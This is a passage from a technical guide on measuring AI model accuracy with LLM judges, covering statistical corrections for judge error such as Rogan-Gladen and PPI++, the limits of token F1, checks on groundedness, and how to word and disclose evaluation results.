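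PPI works unchanged on graded scales because it needs only averages. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a full table comparing judge grades with true grades. In Lee and colleagues' simulation of a judge that favours the middle of a six-grade scale, this correction raised the estimated share of items in the top two grades from 20% to the true 25%. The correction used 200 graded items, and a scale with many grades or some rare ones would need more.

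### Precision compared with the human grades alone

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares these estimators when the sample is drawn at random from the same answers as the test set. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that PPI then has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. With yes-or-no grades and a large sample, PPI++ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach.

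The table below applies their formulas to 200 randomly chosen answers that both people and the judge graded, plus 1,000 that only the judge graded. True accuracy is 0.83.

| 95% margin | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±0.052 | ±0.052 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.087 | ±0.043 |
| PPI | ±0.056 | ±0.039 |
| PPI++ | ±0.044 | ±0.033 |

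With the first judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give a less precise estimate than averaging the 200 human grades and ignoring the judge. PPI++ improves on the human grades alone, but only as much as grading about 70 more answers by hand would. With the second judge, the improvement is equivalent to grading about 280 more.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats the human grades alone, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 0.854. When both are 0.90, the correction is better only if true accuracy is between 0.17 and 0.83, so it would not beat the human grades alone for an assistant that is right 90% of the time.

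They then measured seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena votes. None was accurate enough to improve on the human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between replies. Both tasks involve taste, and a judge that compares short answers with a verified reference may well do better.

PPI++ requires less of the judge, but it doesn't always help much either. Chen, Lu and colleagues tried it on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as the sample. Its 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. However, the 41 to 49 human votes in the sample would give an interval about 0.25 wide by the usual formula, without any judge. The judges' J values in this test were only 0.14 to 0.46.

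The guarantee that PPI++ does no worse than the human grades alone also holds only for large samples. Arawjo cites a finding that PPI can do worse than ordinary statistics when very few answers have human grades, and sets a minimum of 15 for reporting judge statistics.

### When the share of good answers differs

Teams often grade a sample once and reuse it to correct scores on later test sets. The Rogan-Gladen correction can still work when those sets contain a different share of good answers, provided the judge still passes the same share of good answers and the same share of bad ones. PPI may fail in that case because it assumes that the average gap between human and judge grades is unchanged, and this gap depends on the share of good answers.

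Lee and colleagues simulated a test set that was 50% correct, with samples ranging from 25% to 75% correct and a judge whose error rates stayed constant. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was unbiased. PPI was biased by (1 − J) times the difference in percentage correct between the sample and the test set, or up to 10 points here. The human average from the sample was off by up to 25 points.

Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction despite its wider intervals. Their argument is sound if the mix of good and bad answers is all that has changed. But a new batch of questions may also be harder, and its wrong answers may be subtler. The judge's specificity will then probably fall, and neither method will be right. A few dozen expert grades from the new batch would at least show whether the old rates are badly wrong.

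If the team stratified the sample by the judge's verdict, the sample distorts sensitivity and specificity unless it is reweighted, but it still shows what share of passed and of rejected answers are good. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the judge passed 84%, and 96.4% of the passed answers and 56.25% of the rejected ones were good. Weighting these shares by the judge's pass and rejection rates gives an estimated accuracy of 0.84 × 0.964 + 0.16 × 0.5625 = 0.90, which matches the true accuracy.

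### Error rates measured on another system

A judge's error rates measured on one assistant may not be right for correcting the scores of others. Fiedler tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. As in the law example, the judges did not see an answer key. Fiedler used the key in place of expert grades on a third of the questions, then estimated the gap between the models on the other two thirds.

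The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's. "Shared" means that the error rates came from Qwen's answers alone.

| | Biology, Mistral Large as judge | Biology, Gemma 4 31B as judge | Mathematics, Mistral Large as judge | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 | −0.115 | −0.046 | −0.038 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −0.330 | −0.218 | −0.089 | −0.057 |
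| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates (twice the labels) | −0.002 | −0.066 | −0.037 | −0.008 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +0.149 | +0.137 | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +0.142 | +0.133 | −0.007 | −0.004 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Correction with shared rates made the error about 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B as judge and more than twice as large with Mistral Large, and the corrected intervals also excluded zero. This correction keeps the order of the two systems and divides the raw gap by J, so it was bound to make the error larger.

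The cause was a difference in sensitivity, since Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. It also accepted about 60% of Qwen's wrong responses, so at that rate a model that got everything wrong would still score about 0.60. Gemma's raw score of 0.70 was only slightly higher, so correcting it with Qwen's rates gave an accuracy of 0.24, when its true accuracy was 0.77.

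Using separate error rates for each model no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to show which model was better. With Mistral Large as the judge, it ran from −0.64 to +0.53, because the judge's J on Gemma's responses was only 0.09. PPI++ got the direction right but made the gap nearly three times too large, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. PPI++ gives such a poor judge little weight, so its estimate stays close to the result on the graded questions, where Gemma's lead was evidently larger than on the rest.

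The mathematics result is more worrying in one way, because the check that Fiedler recommends gave no clear warning. The check measures J separately for each system and tests whether the two values differ. For mathematics, the intervals around the difference included zero, but shared correction still produced a significant gap between two models that were almost equally accurate. The check also requires expert grades for both systems, so a team that runs it must do most of the expert grading that sharing was meant to avoid.

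Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the error that borrowed rates cause. If the judge's true rates on the system are q₁* and q₀*, and the team uses q₁ and q₀ from another system, the corrected score is off by

[ θ·(q₁* − q₁) + (1 − θ)·(q₀ − q₀*) ] / J,

where J comes from the borrowed rates. Suppose a new assistant is 80% correct and makes subtler mistakes than the old one, so the judge's specificity is 0.5 instead of the borrowed 0.7. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the raw score is 0.82, two points too high. The corrected score is 0.87, nearly seven points too high.

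Differences this large occur in practice. In the analysis of software agents that Ameur and colleagues cite, three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but 18–48% in the longest third. An agent with longer records would therefore get a lower score for the same results, and rates measured on an agent with shorter records would not correct it.

A team could measure the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, or for each topic, as Lee and colleagues suggest. This works if there are only a few groups. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups and found that, with 600 expert grades, the groups with usable error rates together contained only 21% of the answers. With 4,800 grades, they contained 80%.

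Grading a random sample of each system's own answers was much more efficient. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and corrected their scores with shared error rates that were exactly right on average. The corrected scores never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs, and their largest bias was 0.245. A method closely related to PPI++ kept the bias below 0.003 by using human grades for a random sample of each agent's answers. The judges' errors varied strongly between agents in these simulations, so the gain would be smaller where errors are more uniform.

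Even valid corrections can make a ranking less accurate by adding noise. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues counted how often the six models came out in exactly the right order.

| Judge and share of votes in the sample | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1, 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% | 61% | 75% |

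GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, and correcting them from a small sample did more harm than good.

### Methods that use limits on judge error

With few expert grades, the measured error rates can be implausible by chance. To be cautious, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer), the source of the earlier bounds, uses lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity instead of the measured values. In the worked example, these limits are about 0.84 and 0.62, so a score of 0.80 gives a true accuracy between 0.68 and 0.95, before allowing for sampling error in the score. This range is wider than the Rogan-Gladen interval, but it stays valid if the judge does better on the test set than on the sample.

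To get a more precise single estimate, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* finds the accuracy and judge error rates that best explain all the grades, while keeping the error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the human grades. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, and by up to about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The typical error therefore fell by up to about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when human grades were scarce.

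If the limits exclude the judge's true error rates, however, the estimate has a bias that more data won't remove. The paper's theory covers fixed limits, but the method takes its limits from the same human grades it uses for the estimate.

Some teams only need to know whether accuracy exceeds a required level. *Noisy but Valid* sets a pass mark for the judge score that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose a company requires 80% accuracy and accepts a 5% risk of approving an assistant that falls short. With the judge and sample sizes of the worked example, the judge score must be above 0.83. A judge score of 0.80 would fail, even though it gives a corrected accuracy estimate of 0.83, because true accuracy could easily be below 0.80. The paper acknowledges that tests based on PPI are more likely to approve an assistant that meets the requirement, but its own method has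 the advantage of showing how the judge's errors affect the decision.

### When to correct and when to report the human grades

All these corrections treat the expert grades as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the grades contain mistakes, the measured error rates describe the judge's agreement with the graders, not with the correct answers. In the earlier case, the judge is perfect, the assistant is 90% correct, and one expert mislabels 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The judge score of 0.90 is right, but the Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI would both change it to 0.86, the share that the expert marks correct. A team with unreliable expert grades should improve them before correcting the judge score.

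If the expert sample is a random draw from the answers in the report, the average human grade is already an unbiased estimate of accuracy, and the only reason to add the judge's grades is to narrow the confidence interval. With many more judge grades than human ones, PPI++ narrows it by about 17% if the squared correlation between judge and human grades is 0.31, as it is for the moderate judge. If the squared correlation is 0.1, the interval narrows by only about 5%, which isn't worth the extra explanation.

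PPI++ is worth using when the judge agrees well with the experts and has graded several times as many answers as they have, and the expert sample has at least a few dozen answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction is better when the expert sample comes from an earlier batch with a different share of good answers, provided that the system and the judge haven't changed and J is high. A team comparing systems needs an expert sample from each one, preferably with the same questions. If it has expert grades for only one system, it should correct only that system's score, leave the comparison uncorrected, and warn that the judge may favour either system.

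The team should choose the correction method before it sees the results, because different methods can give estimates that differ enough to change the conclusion. Fiedler warns against picking whichever estimator gives the most favourable result, and recommends making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between systems.

For many teams, the human grades will be enough on their own. If experts grade 200 randomly chosen answers from the expense assistant and find 166 correct, the team can report an accuracy of 83%, plus or minus five points, without relying on the judge.

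## Reporting judge scores beside token F1

A team without enough expert grades can report a judge-free metric as its main result and use the judge score to help interpret it. In question answering, the usual choices are exact match and token F1, which compare an answer with the reference answer by a fixed rule. These metrics also make mistakes, but mostly different ones from an LLM judge, so a team can learn from cases where the metric and the judge disagree.

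### How exact match and token F1 work

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2c / (a + r),

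where c is the number of shared words, a the number of words in the answer and r the number in the reference.

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" has a token F1 of 1. "The country is Sweden" has four words, one of which matches, so its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.40.

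Most scripts tidy the text first. The one for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, lowercases the text and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". "The country is Sweden" then has three words and scores 2/(3 + 1) = 0.50. Two reasonable scripts therefore differ by ten points on this answer. Removing punctuation can also hide errors, because it makes "$1.50" identical to "$150".

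The table scores some answers to the expense question, whose reference answer is "30 days from the end of the trip".

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1, every word | F1, without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days from the end of the trip | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| You have 30 days from the end of the trip to file your claim | Yes | 0 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 30 days | Yes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
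| Thirty days after you return | Yes | 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 60 days from the end of the trip | No | 0 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 30 days from the day you book | No | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The answer from the old policy, "60 days from the end of the trip", differs from the reference in one word of eight and scores higher than three of the four correct answers. A cut-off doesn't solve this, because any cut-off low enough to pass the bare "30 days" also passes both wrong answers. Exact match rejects both wrong answers but also rejects three correct ones.

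A set of entirely correct but wordy answers could have an average token F1 of 0.60, and so could a mixture of perfect and useless answers. An average of 0.60 therefore does not mean that 60% of the answers are right.

### F1 or a judge as the primary measure of correctness

F1 has several advantages as a primary metric. Its rule is fixed, so anyone with the saved answers and the script can reproduce the score in five years, when the provider may have retired the judge model. Running it on every version of a system costs almost nothing. Its errors are also easy to inspect, because a reader who doubts a score can count the matching words.

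Token F1's main weakness is that it measures wording, which depends heavily on the instructions the system received. Chen, Gu and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations. They kept the model fixed (GPT-4o-mini, with the whole conversation in its prompt) and changed only the answering prompt. Average F1 was 18.7 with one earlier paper's prompt, 36.1 with another's, and 52.9 with a prompt for terse answers.

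They attribute the whole 34-point swing to verbosity. They report only F1 for the three prompts, so a change in correctness could account for some of the swing, but verbosity is the more likely cause of most of it. A team that ran its own assistant with a terse prompt and compared its F1 with the published score of a wordier assistant could report a large gain even if its answers were no more correct.

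For this reason, Chen, Gu and colleagues use a judge score as the primary metric on all their question-answering benchmarks. But they do not report comparing that judge with human grades, and they acknowledge that lenient judge prompts can reverse the ranking of methods on conversational questions. Both metrics are therefore sensitive to a prompt, F1 to the one used to generate the answers and the judge score to the one given to the judge. Using the same answering prompt for every system reduces F1's sensitivity but doesn't remove the problem, because some models write longer answers under the same instructions.

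*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of metric with human grades. Eight models answered questions from four extractive datasets, in which the answer is usually a short phrase from a given passage. Two authors marked 1,288 answers to 161 questions as correct or incorrect. The team tried six cut-offs for turning F1 scores into yes-or-no verdicts. The table gives the correlation with the human grades, averaged over the eight models.

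| Metric | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.220 |
| F1 of at least 0.8 | 0.237 |
| F1 of at least 0.5 | 0.404 |
| F1 of at least 0.3 (the best of the six) | 0.451 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.750 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.847 |

The correlation for F1 was highest at the lowest cut-off tested, so an even lower cut-off might have given a slightly higher one. That still seems unlikely to have matched the judges' correlation.

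The choice of metric also affected which model scored higher. On DROP, a dataset of mostly numerical questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 45.1 and the much larger Qwen 2 72B had 25.6. All three judges scored the larger model higher, by 14 to 22 points. Wordy answers are a plausible reason. One answer in the study was "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made", and the reference answer was "2". The human grader and the Qwen judge both accepted it, but its F1 is 0 because it shares no word with the reference.

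A judge can also rank systems in the wrong order. *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems* (Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues) compared two versions of an assistant that answers consultants' questions from company documents. The test set had 50 questions in Portuguese, and the judge was Prometheus 2, a model trained for grading.

| | With GPT-4o-mini | With Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average grade (1–5) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
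| Judge's average grade (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) | 0.406 | 0.436 |
| BLEU (overlap of word sequences) | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word meanings) | 0.692 | 0.709 |

The experts clearly preferred the Gemini version, and it also scored higher on every judge-free metric, but the judge rated the two versions about equally. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.25. When it compared the two answers side by side instead of grading each alone, it chose Gemini's 60% of the time, while the experts chose Gemini's 75% of the time. This is one small comparison, and the experts who graded the answers had also written the references, so they may have liked answers that resembled their own. Miyaji and colleagues show that crude metrics can be right when a judge is wrong, but they don't show how often this happens.

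Token F1 can be biased too. With a cut-off, it has a sensitivity and a specificity, as a judge does, and these can differ between systems. In the study by Ho and colleagues, F1 with a cut-off of 0.3 had a correlation with human judgments of 0.69 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B but 0.27 for answers from Mixtral 8x7B. Comparing two models by F1, as by a judge score, therefore assumes that the error rates are the same for both. Unlike with a judge, a team can often find the cause of F1's errors by looking at the length and format of the answers.

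### Why a published correlation does not validate a new judge

The figures from Ho and colleagues are good evidence that F1 is a poor measure of correctness for answers like those in the study. They provide little evidence of how well a different judge would do on different answers, so they alone don't justify making an unchecked judge the primary metric.

The three judges in the study differed a good deal even under favourable conditions. Each received a reference answer, the research team had removed the questions whose reference was wrong (39 of the original 200), and most answers were names, numbers and places. The best judge's correlation with people was 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for job titles. For the question "What profession did Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton share?", the reference was "actor", and the judge accepted an answer that listed five professions. The human grader rejected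 it. F1 would also have given it a low score, 0.22, because the long list reduces precision to 1/8.

Questions about company policy may be more like the job titles than the numbers, since a good answer often has several parts and a response can include too many or too few. The human grades are also a weak standard, because only one person graded each answer. A high correlation would not show whether a judge score is too high or too low.

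F1's weakness is also not evidence that the judge is reliable. If F1 correlates with human ratings at 0.45 on a new test set, an unchecked judge could correlate with them at 0.85 or at 0.25. If neither metric suits a team's answers, the team needs a small sample graded by experts as its primary evidence, with both automatic scores as supporting evidence.

### Short answers and free-form answers

F1 works best when the reference is a short name, date or number and the system answers in the same form. Chen, Gu and colleagues note that verbosity matters less on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, because its references are short phrases such as "Eiffel Tower". Verbosity can still matter there if a system puts the phrase in a sentence. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) similarly treat exact match or F1 with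 a cut-off as suitable for short factual answers and an LLM judge as suitable for answers whose wording varies.

Short correct answers can still score low when something has more than one name. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gives the example of "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots". Exact match gives it 0 and F1 gives it 0.40, the same as "The country is Sweden". Listing the common variants as extra references and taking the best score fixes most such cases, which is easy for a few hundred questions.

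F1 fails on free-form answers. For "What should I do if I lost my receipt?", two good answers may have few words in common, and a bad answer can score well by repeating words from the policy. One remedy is to ask the assistant for a short final answer after its explanation and calculate F1 on that answer alone. The report should then state that the score excludes the explanation. Another remedy is to list the facts a good answer must contain, such as the form's name and the deadline, and have a program look for them.

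*ListQA* shows how a judge score can be justified as the primary metric in such cases. It contains 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, and an LLM judge decides whether the two match. The resulting score is also an F1, but it counts list items instead of words. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked this score against human grades for 3,313 items from three models and found a correlation of 0.965. They report the judge-based score as a headline result and describe a version based on word overlap as a cheaper but less discriminating substitute. They also used the judge on 31 models that the check did not cover, which is reasonable but assumes that the agreement with human grades holds for those models too.

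### Judge-free evidence about groundedness

F1 against a reference answer does not measure groundedness, because the calculation does not use the retrieved passages. A correct "30 days" gets the same F1 whether the assistant found it in the policy or guessed it. The outdated "60 days from the end of the trip" gets 0.88 whether or not a passage supports it.

Extra claims lower F1 whether they are supported or not. Suppose the assistant gives the reference answer word for word and adds "Claims above $500 need your manager's approval", which the policy supports. F1 falls to 0.70. If it instead adds the invented "The company pays late claims at half the normal rate", F1 falls to 0.62, only because the invented sentence is three words longer. F1 therefore provides no check on a groundedness score reported beside it. A team needs other evidence that doesn't depend on an LLM judge, and several kinds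 are available.

To check for **matched quotations**, the assistant quotes the sentence it relied on, and a program looks for that exact text in the retrieved passages. If the text is missing, the assistant has misquoted or invented it, unless the only difference is in spacing or punctuation. A matching quotation may still be irrelevant. For example, an assistant could quote the rule on manager approval to support a claim about deadlines.

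A program checks that each citation points to a document that the search returned for that question. If the documents carry dates, it can also check that the cited version is still in force, which would catch a "60 days" answer that cites the old policy. A valid citation, like a matched quotation, doesn't show that the document supports the claim.

**Retrieval hit rate** is the share of questions for which the search returned a passage that contains the answer. Someone has to record the right passages for each question once, and a program can then compute the rate. The hit rate limits how many correct answers can be grounded. If it is 85% and the assistant gets 90% of the questions right, it answered at least 5% of the questions correctly when the search had returned none of the recorded passages. Those answers may rest on a passage that nobody recorded. Otherwise, they came from the model's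 training data or were guesses.

If F1 hardly changes when the team removes the passages from the prompt, the model is probably answering from memory. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran added the source text instead of removing it. When they gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question, scores rose by 34 to 65 points, so the models clearly used the page. Their metric relied on a judge, but a team with short answers can run the same comparison with F1.

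These measures can show that a high groundedness score is implausible, for example if a judge calls 95% of answers grounded when a fifth of the quotations do not exist. They do not measure the share of claims that the passages support.

### Reading the two scores together

Most teams track F1 and a judge score across versions of a system. Before interpreting a change, a team should rerun the old version to see how much the scores vary by chance. Chen, Gu and colleagues report an estimate of this variation for each benchmark, ranging from 0.2 to 3.0 points for those with a judge score. The guide below applies to changes clearly larger than the chance variation.

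| What moved | Likely causes | Answers to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise | Better answers; test questions that leaked into the prompt; a return to facts that only an outdated reference supports | A random sample of those that improved on both, compared with the source documents |
| Both fall | Worse search results; more refusals or cut-off answers; references that no longer match the documents | Those that got worse on both, starting with empty answers and questions where the search missed |
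| Only F1 moves | Longer, shorter or differently formatted answers; a new F1 script; a real change that the judge misses | Those with the largest change in F1 and the same verdict |
| Only the judge moves | A change in a decisive word; correct paraphrases; a new judge model or prompt; a style that the judge favours | Those whose verdict changed while F1 stayed about the same |

**Both scores rising** is the most reassuring pattern, because verbosity and a judge's blind spots rarely raise both together. But the two scores are not independent if the judge also uses the reference answers. If the test set still recorded the old policy's "60 days", an assistant that went back to that policy would gain on both. Someone should therefore compare the answers whose scores rose with the current documents, not just with the references.

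When both scores fall, the most useful number to check next is the retrieval hit rate. If it fell too, the search is probably at fault. Otherwise, the team should check whether the documents have changed, because an assistant that correctly switches to a new rule will lose points on both scores until someone updates the reference answers.

If F1 changes but the judge scores don't, the team can look at precision and recall separately. Suppose a new version starts every reply with "According to the travel policy". The answer "According to the travel policy, 30 days from the end of the trip" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 8/13, so its F1 is 0.76 instead of 1.00. If recall is steady across the test set and precision has dropped, the answers have probably just become longer. A fall in recall is more worrying because the answers are missing more words from the reference, although changing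 "30 days" to "thirty days" would also lower recall.

A steady judge score does not prove that nothing changed. If a judge already passes 95% of answers, its score has little room to rise, and in the study by Miyaji and colleagues the judge missed a difference that the experts and the simple metrics both detected. If the search starts to return outdated documents, F1 can also fall while the judge score stays steady, because a judge that doesn't receive the reference answers, as in the Kubernetes study by Palnikov and Gavrilova, usually cannot detect the problem.

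**Only the judge score moves.** Some of the most important changes to answers barely affect F1. Suppose an update corrects 100 of 1,000 answers from "60 days from the end of the trip" to "30 days from the end of the trip". Average F1 rises by only about one point, because each corrected answer gains 0.125. A good judge's score rises by ten points, which correctly reflects the improvement.

The same pattern appears if the judge has changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model. To check, the team can run the current judge on the saved answers from the old version. If their score has changed too, the judge caused at least part of the change. If it has not, someone should read the answers whose verdicts changed and decide whether the facts differ or only the tone. Twenty or thirty answers are often enough to see which is more common.

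If the scores move in opposite directions, as they did between the two models on DROP, the advice in both of the last two rows applies. The team should check answer length first because that takes only a minute.

The two scores are also useful together when evaluating a single version. When the judge rejects an answer with a high F1, the answer is often a near-copy of the reference with one decisive error. If it is not, the judge has probably made a mistake. When the judge accepts an answer with a low F1, either the answer is a correct paraphrase or the judge is too lenient. Reading some answers of each kind quickly shows what kinds of error the judge makes, but it misses answers that both metrics get wrong.

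Ho and colleagues suggest combining the two by accepting every exact match automatically and sending only the remaining answers to the judge. In their tests, this usually changed the judge score by less than one point compared with judging everything. It saves money and prevents the judge from rejecting an answer identical to the reference. Averaging F1 and the judge score into a single number is worse, because it hides the disagreements that make the pair useful.

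### What to disclose

The report should include enough detail for a reader to repeat both measurements. For the judge, it should give the model version, the full prompt and settings, and the number of runs per answer. It should also state whether the judge received the reference answers or the passages, how the software turned its replies into grades, what happened to refusals and unreadable replies, and whether the judge and the assistant come from the same model family. For F1, it should describe how the script normalizes the text and handles multiple references, and include the answering prompt and each system's average answer length. Releasing the answers and verdicts lets others try a different judge.

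In his seven-item reporting checklist, Fiedler assumes that the team has some human grades. A team without any can still fill in the checklist, and the items it leaves blank are informative.

| Item on the checklist | Entry for an unchecked judge |
|---|---|
| What the number estimates, and whether it is corrected | Share of answers that the judge marked correct, uncorrected |
| Whether the claim is about one system or a comparison | One entry for each claim |
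| Size and design of the human-graded sample, and whether systems share it | None |
| Confidence intervals, and the randomness they cover | Sampling of questions only |
| The judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals | Not measured |
| For comparisons, the difference in J between the systems, with an interval | Not measured |
| A weaker claim if these figures are poor | No claim about accuracy or small differences |

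Fiedler particularly emphasizes the last three items. The advice to weaken the claim when J is low should apply at least as strongly when nobody has measured J. Otherwise, a team could make a stronger claim by skipping the check.

Teams that have checked their judge against human grades can use the results to decide how prominent each score should be. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of whether models ask the right questions before they write up a scientific task. An expert graded 80 cases, and the team measured the judge's agreement with those grades on each metric. The main judge had a kappa of 0.64 on whether the final write-up resolved the planted problem. Kappa was between 0.05 and 0.19 across three judges on whether the model had pointed out contradictions and whether it had kept to the user's intent. The paper reports these last two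 metrics "only as secondary diagnostics".

Somasekharan and colleagues still use one of the two weak metrics in their benchmark's headline rates, although they demote it elsewhere. That metric is the judge's decision on whether the write-up kept to the user's intent, and a case must also pass it to count as a success. A team that follows their example should check that no low-agreement grade enters its main result through a filter or a combined score.

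### Wording the result

The wording should make clear what the judge did and what people did. Scores from an unchecked judge don't support claims such as "the assistant is 80% accurate" or "the hallucination rate is 5%". Column headings should be just as clear, because readers often see a table without the text. "Judge-marked correct (unchecked)" is a better heading than "Accuracy".

The three examples below use invented results for the expense assistant. For an unchecked judge, F1 comes first:

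> Average token F1 was 0.61 on 1,000 questions (95% interval 0.59 to 0.63). As a secondary signal, an LLM judge marked 80% of the answers correct. We have not compared its verdicts with human grades, so the 80% is not an estimate of accuracy.

For a validated judge, the sentence gives the agreement and both error rates. The figures come from the invented table of 200 graded answers:

> The judge marked 80% of 1,000 answers correct. On a separate random sample of 200 answers from the same assistant, the judge agreed with expert grades on 87% (kappa 0.62, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.75). It accepted 90% of the answers the experts graded correct and rejected 75% of those they graded incorrect.

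This still does not give the assistant's accuracy, but a reader can calculate roughly how far off the judge score might be. For a corrected judge, the team can state an accuracy, here from the PPI++ method:

> We estimate that the assistant answers 82% of questions correctly (95% interval 77% to 86%). The estimate combines expert grades on 200 randomly chosen answers with the judge's verdicts on those answers and 1,000 others.

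Once the team has a corrected estimate, F1 becomes secondary, because it measures only word overlap, while expert grades measure correctness directly. F1 is still worth reporting because the team can calculate it as soon as the next version is ready, before any expert has graded an answer.
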